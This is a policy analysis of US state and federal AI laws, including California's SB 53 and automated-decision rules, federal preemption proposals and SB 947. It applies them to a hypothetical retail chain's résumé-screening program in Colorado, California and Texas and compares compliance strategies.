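The state laws that alarm AI developers most are largely irrelevant to the retail chain. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required safety measures before training and before release, aimed at preventing "critical harms" such as mass-casualty events, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers would also have had to build in a way to shut their models down, and the bill would have created new liability for harm.

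Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill on September 29, 2024. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes his letter, which warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The National Law Review's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Act* reports a second objection, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That objection would favor laws like Colorado's, which regulate systems by how they are used and therefore reach far more businesses.

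A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of the law's duties apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only a few models passed that computing threshold at the time. A large retailer could meet the revenue test, but it would not train such a model, and using a vendor's model does not count.

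Covered developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI-assisted weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or immediately if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

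New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, so the patchwork for frontier developers consists of three laws that largely match. New York, however, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois adds outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing earlier efforts, and called the process "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

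Comments by Trustible on SB 1047 or SB 53 are hard to find, which is unsurprising because its customers mostly use AI rather than train frontier models.

### How the federal proposals narrowed

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Trustible had thought Senate rules on budget bills might force its removal, but political opposition led senators to remove it first. Blackburn withdrew from a compromise on a five-year moratorium because it might have overridden Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Seventeen Republican governors and 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states had also objected.

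This fits a forecast in Trustible's *Predicting the future* that there would be no "red or blue state approach to AI" in 2025. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than 75% of that year's AI bills, but Republicans had introduced nearly 41% of those that became law. Still, Republicans tended to favor liability protections and limits on government use, and Democrats transparency and consumer protection.

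President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the order to have little practical effect in the short and medium term.

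However, the federal pressure stalled or changed frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. States turned to chatbot safety partly because the order exempted child protection.

The courts have settled very little. MultiState reported no federal lawsuits, but it overlooked the Justice Department's part in xAI's case against Colorado. The state replaced its law before any court ruled on that case.

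On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Vorys' *Federal vs. State* describes the proposal as a four-page blueprint with six objectives, including child safety, intellectual property and innovation, and a call to preempt state AI laws. House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the blueprint, but it has no legal force. A broad override would also be harder to get through Congress than the 2025 moratorium was. The Center for American Progress notes that a proposal outside the budget process would probably need 60 Senate votes, and therefore support from both parties.

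The bipartisan proposals have been much narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked certain state laws on AI development for three years. Goodwin thought it would leave much of the patchwork intact, while Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its preemption "sweeping" and the draft harmful on balance unless amended. Both descriptions can be accurate because few state laws regulate AI development, but those few include the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

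Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more precise. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors and state rules for companies that use AI. On November 19, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one.

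A federal floor would protect people in states that do little about frontier risks without weakening stricter state laws. But it would not create a single rulebook, since developers would still have to follow the stricter states' laws, and someone would have to decide which laws count as stricter. A single federal standard would appeal to frontier developers because they release the same models nationwide and the state laws already resemble one another. The retail chain would gain nothing from either version, because both leave the rules on its hiring, pricing and chatbots to the states.

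## How Kierce advises companies to prepare, tested on a hiring tool

Kierce advises companies to build one set of internal procedures around what AI laws have in common, and to check each new law against them. In his Unite.AI interview, he listed six expectations that recur across jurisdictions: an inventory, transparency, accountability, risk assessment, human oversight and documentation. A company that has a standing procedure for each, such as an approval step or a human review, only needs to add what a new law requires beyond those procedures.

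He sums this up as "Say It, Do It, Prove It", meaning that a company states its rules for using AI, follows them and keeps evidence that it did. Keeping the evidence takes the most work. The retail chain can write a policy in an afternoon saying that recruiters check every rejection, but somebody has to record every day who checked which application.

Xikis (2026), in *AI Governance in the States*, sees some of the same overlap, naming notice and disclosure duties as a common theme, but warns that state lawmakers are "not all moving in the same direction". IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) sorts the duties in state laws into twelve types. It lists eight for Colorado's 2024 law, but only three each for California's and New York's frontier-model laws. So the law that best fitted Kierce's list never took effect. His list still describes what a careful company would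 do, but less of it is law in Colorado than he could have expected in February.

### Assessing the use and not the model

Kierce assesses the risk of each use of a model instead of giving the model a single rating, which also helps a company see which laws apply. Suppose the chain uses its scoring model in three ways: to reject low scorers automatically, to sort applications that recruiters then read in full, and to choose who sees its job advertisements. California's rules on automated decisions cover only the automatic rejections. Colorado's cover those and perhaps the sorting too, because an applicant's ranking can affect who gets an interview. Both states exclude advertising.

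The chain still needs to know which model it is using. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that companies often get little information about what changed between model versions and have to do their own assessments. If the inventory lists the model and version beside each use, the chain can find every affected use when the vendor announces a change. Colorado's new law helps because, according to Davis Polk, it requires developers to tell deployers about material updates.

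### The first 90 days

In Kierce's plan for the first 90 days, a company starts by finding the AI systems it already uses and naming an owner for each. It then classifies the uses by risk and adds approval steps. Finally, it sets up monitoring, evidence collection, and a way to escalate problems.

This order makes sense because reviewers need to know which uses matter before they start approving anything. Kierce told CHAI that a hospital system may have hundreds or thousands of AI uses and only a handful of people to review them. The chain's reviewers should look at its hiring program long before the program that books meeting rooms.

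But a company shouldn't wait until the last stage to monitor a risky system. The chain should compare the program's results for men and women as soon as it lists the program in its inventory, because the program is already rejecting applicants.

The plan also produces no notices for applicants, the first thing Colorado and California require. A company that started in early December 2026 would finish in early March, two months after both states' duties begin on January 1. It would have to write its notices and appoint human reviewers first, and fill in the rest of the inventory later.

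### California's rules on automated decisions

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to businesses that law covers. A business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan puts at about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Insurers are exempt for data that the state's insurance code governs, but not for data on their job applicants.

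The regulations define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Technology does so when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

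Earlier proposals would also have covered technology that only helps people decide. Responding to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency defended the narrower definition, saying it targets a higher-risk use of the technology.

The main duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", one that provides or denies lending, housing, education, health care or work. Decisions about work include hiring, pay, promotion, task assignment and dismissal.

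The business must give a prominent notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must explain the specific purpose, how the technology reaches its output, what part the output plays in the decision, and the person's rights. The business can leave out trade secrets.

People can generally opt out of having ADMT make decisions about them. A business doesn't have to offer this choice if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In hiring, a business is also exempt if it uses ADMT solely to assess how well the applicant could do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A business that relies on an exception must tell applicants so in its notice.

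When a person requests access, the business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed that person's information, and how the result affected the decision.

**Risk assessment.** The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of the use, and may count unlawful discrimination among the risks. Someone with authority to help decide whether the use goes ahead must approve the assessment. The business must review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

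The notice, opt-out and access duties start on January 1, 2027. The business has until December 31, 2027 to complete the risk assessment for uses that began before 2026 and are still going, but it must assess newer uses before starting them. Kierce's "Prove It" advice is close to a legal requirement here. By April 1, 2028, an executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out its 2026 and 2027 assessments, and the agency can demand the full reports at 30 days' notice.

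One provision directly supports Kierce's mapping advice. A business may reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another purpose, including one written for another state's law, if it adds anything California requires that the original lacks.

### SB 7 and its successor

California's SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", would have added to the rules for hiring by requiring written notice to job applicants as well as employees, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its "overly broad restrictions".

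He signed a successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, lists it among eight AI bills that unions had pressed him to sign. He signed only some of them. The new law concentrates on discipline and dismissal. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for either. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the worker must receive a notice. The duties start on July 1, 2027 and apply to employers of any size.

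SB 947 therefore adds little to the chain's work on its hiring program. But the same law firm points out that California's civil-rights rules have applied to automated hiring tools since October 2025.

### One résumé-screening program in three states

Suppose the chain has stores in Colorado, California and Texas and uses the vendor's program to score résumés in all three. Applicants in Denver, Fresno and Houston each score 41 out of 100. Recruiters interview people who score above 60, and nobody reads the other applications.

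Colorado's new law entitles the Denver applicant to a public notice, an explanation of the rejection and, on request, a human review. If the program misread her employment dates, she can have them corrected, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that this right doesn't cover the score itself.

The chain must give the Fresno applicant a fuller notice before it collects his résumé. California's rules apply because no person considered his application. He can opt out or appeal unless the chain relies on the hiring exception. He can also ask how the program arrived at 41, but the chain doesn't have to explain unless he asks.

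TRAIGA protects the Houston applicant much less. The Texas law covers deployers as well as developers, as the law firm Lathrop GPM notes, but it bans only intentional discrimination and gives no right to appeal.

| Control | What one version can do | What still needs state-specific work |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and owner | Record the program, its version, its purpose and who is responsible | Note whether recruiters read every application (California) and whether scores affect the outcome (Colorado) |
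| Vendor questionnaire | Collect intended uses, training data, known limits and updates | California vendors must share the facts the chain needs for its risk assessment, if they trained the program on personal information |
| Bias testing | Help to find unlawful discrimination in every state | Show that California's hiring exception applies; in Texas, keep evidence of intent |
| Risk assessment | Describe the program's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards | Required in California but not Colorado; California sets the contents, approval and filing dates |
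| Notice before use | Share one web page and a plain description of the program | California requires much more detail, including rights and any exception |
| Explanation of a rejection | Draw on the same record of the score and how recruiters used it | Colorado requires it within 30 days; California requires it on request |
| Human review | Use the same trained reviewers, with power to reverse a rejection | Instructions, deadlines and the conditions for offering a review differ |
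| Opt-out | Little to share | California only, unless an exception applies |
| Records | Keep them while the program is in use and for at least five years | Colorado requires at least three years |

The chain can use most of the same internal work in each state, but it has to vary most of what applicants receive. Human review is the best candidate for sharing. If the chain gives every rejected applicant in Colorado and California an appeal that meets California's standard, it no longer has to run an opt-out in California, and it has most of what it needs for Colorado's review. In his advice to CHAI on training, Kierce said that people who oversee AI must learn to recognize its limits and know when to override it. California's test similarly requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output.

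The chain could instead have recruiters read every application properly before rejecting anyone. That would take its program outside California's ADMT duties. In Colorado, a log of those reviews would help the chain rebut the October draft rules' presumption that the score influenced the decision. But if 50,000 people apply in California each year and a proper review takes five minutes, the chain needs more than 4,000 hours of recruiters' time a year, or about two full-time jobs. It could probably afford that, but it bought the program so that recruiters wouldn't have to read every application.

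Shared controls can also create new duties. If the chain tests the program for racial bias using data on individual applicants' race, it is processing what California calls sensitive personal information. That requires a risk assessment even if recruiters make every decision. Comparing men and women does not require one, because sex is not on California's list of sensitive information. Testing for racial bias is still worth doing despite the added duty.

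### Law by law, or the strictest rule everywhere

A National Law Review article on California's regulations gives companies two choices, a "high-water-mark approach" or state-by-state compliance. Kierce's approach falls between them, with a shared set of controls and additional work specific to each state.

Complying law by law matches each state's requirements most closely. In Texas, the chain does only what Texas law requires, and its lawyers can check each duty against the statute that created it. This is probably the best choice for a company with 20 employees, one hiring tool and offices only in Colorado. The chain, however, would duplicate work, because separate teams would ask the same vendor for the same facts and train the same recruiters twice.

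Applying the strictest rule everywhere is simpler to explain to staff, but no state is strictest on everything. California requires the longer notice, while Colorado covers more programs and requires an explanation even when no one asks for one. A company that combined the strictest parts would follow stricter rules than any state imposes. That may be worthwhile for notices, since showing Texans the California version costs almost nothing, but offering appeals to every rejected applicant in Texas would cost much more.

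The main danger in Kierce's approach is that a shared label can hide differences between laws. The National Law Review's *The Fragmentation Problem* (2025) argues that state laws use "fundamentally different regulatory frameworks". For example, "human oversight" can refer to three different things. A program can fall outside California's privacy rules if a person reviews the evidence before the decision. Colorado requires a review after a bad outcome if the applicant asks for one. SB 947 requires corroboration before a dismissal. A manager who ticks one box marked "human oversight" for all three could break two of them. The mapping needs to specify who reviews what and when, and a lawyer should check it.

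Colorado's change of law is a fair test of the three strategies. If the chain had started Kierce's 90-day plan when his interview appeared, around mid-February 2026, it would have finished at about the time Colorado replaced the law in mid-May. Its inventory, vendor documents and trained reviewers would all still have been useful. Colorado would no longer have required the impact assessment, but the chain could have reused much of it for California. The chain would mainly have lost the Colorado-specific work, such as a procedure for reporting discrimination to the attorney general.

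A chain working law by law would have lost more if it had started early, because it would have written its risk program and assessment for a statute that no longer exists. It would have lost nothing by waiting, but waiting was risky because the old law was due to take effect on June 30, only weeks after the repeal. The strictest-rule strategy would have done worst. Colorado's 2024 law was the most demanding on discrimination, so the chain would have extended its annual assessments and reporting procedures to stores in states that had never required them.

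Shared controls still go beyond what some states require, such as the risk assessment in Colorado and the search for accidental gaps in results in Texas. The bias testing is worth doing anyway, because ordinary discrimination law still applies. Voluntary promises need more caution. If the chain announces that a person reviews every rejection and its Houston recruiters skip the reviews, it may have deceived applicants, even though Texas doesn't require the promise. Records carry a similar risk. If a test finds a gap and the chain does nothing, the record would help anyone trying to show that the chain knew about it.

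Independent evidence that AI governance programs lower compliance costs or reduce harm is hard to find. Regulators have not provided it either. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's Department of Law offered no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses, and asks it to publish one. The chain could gather some evidence of its own by tracking the hours it spends on each state's requirements, how many rejections its reviewers reverse, and whether the gap between men and women shrinks after it changes the program.
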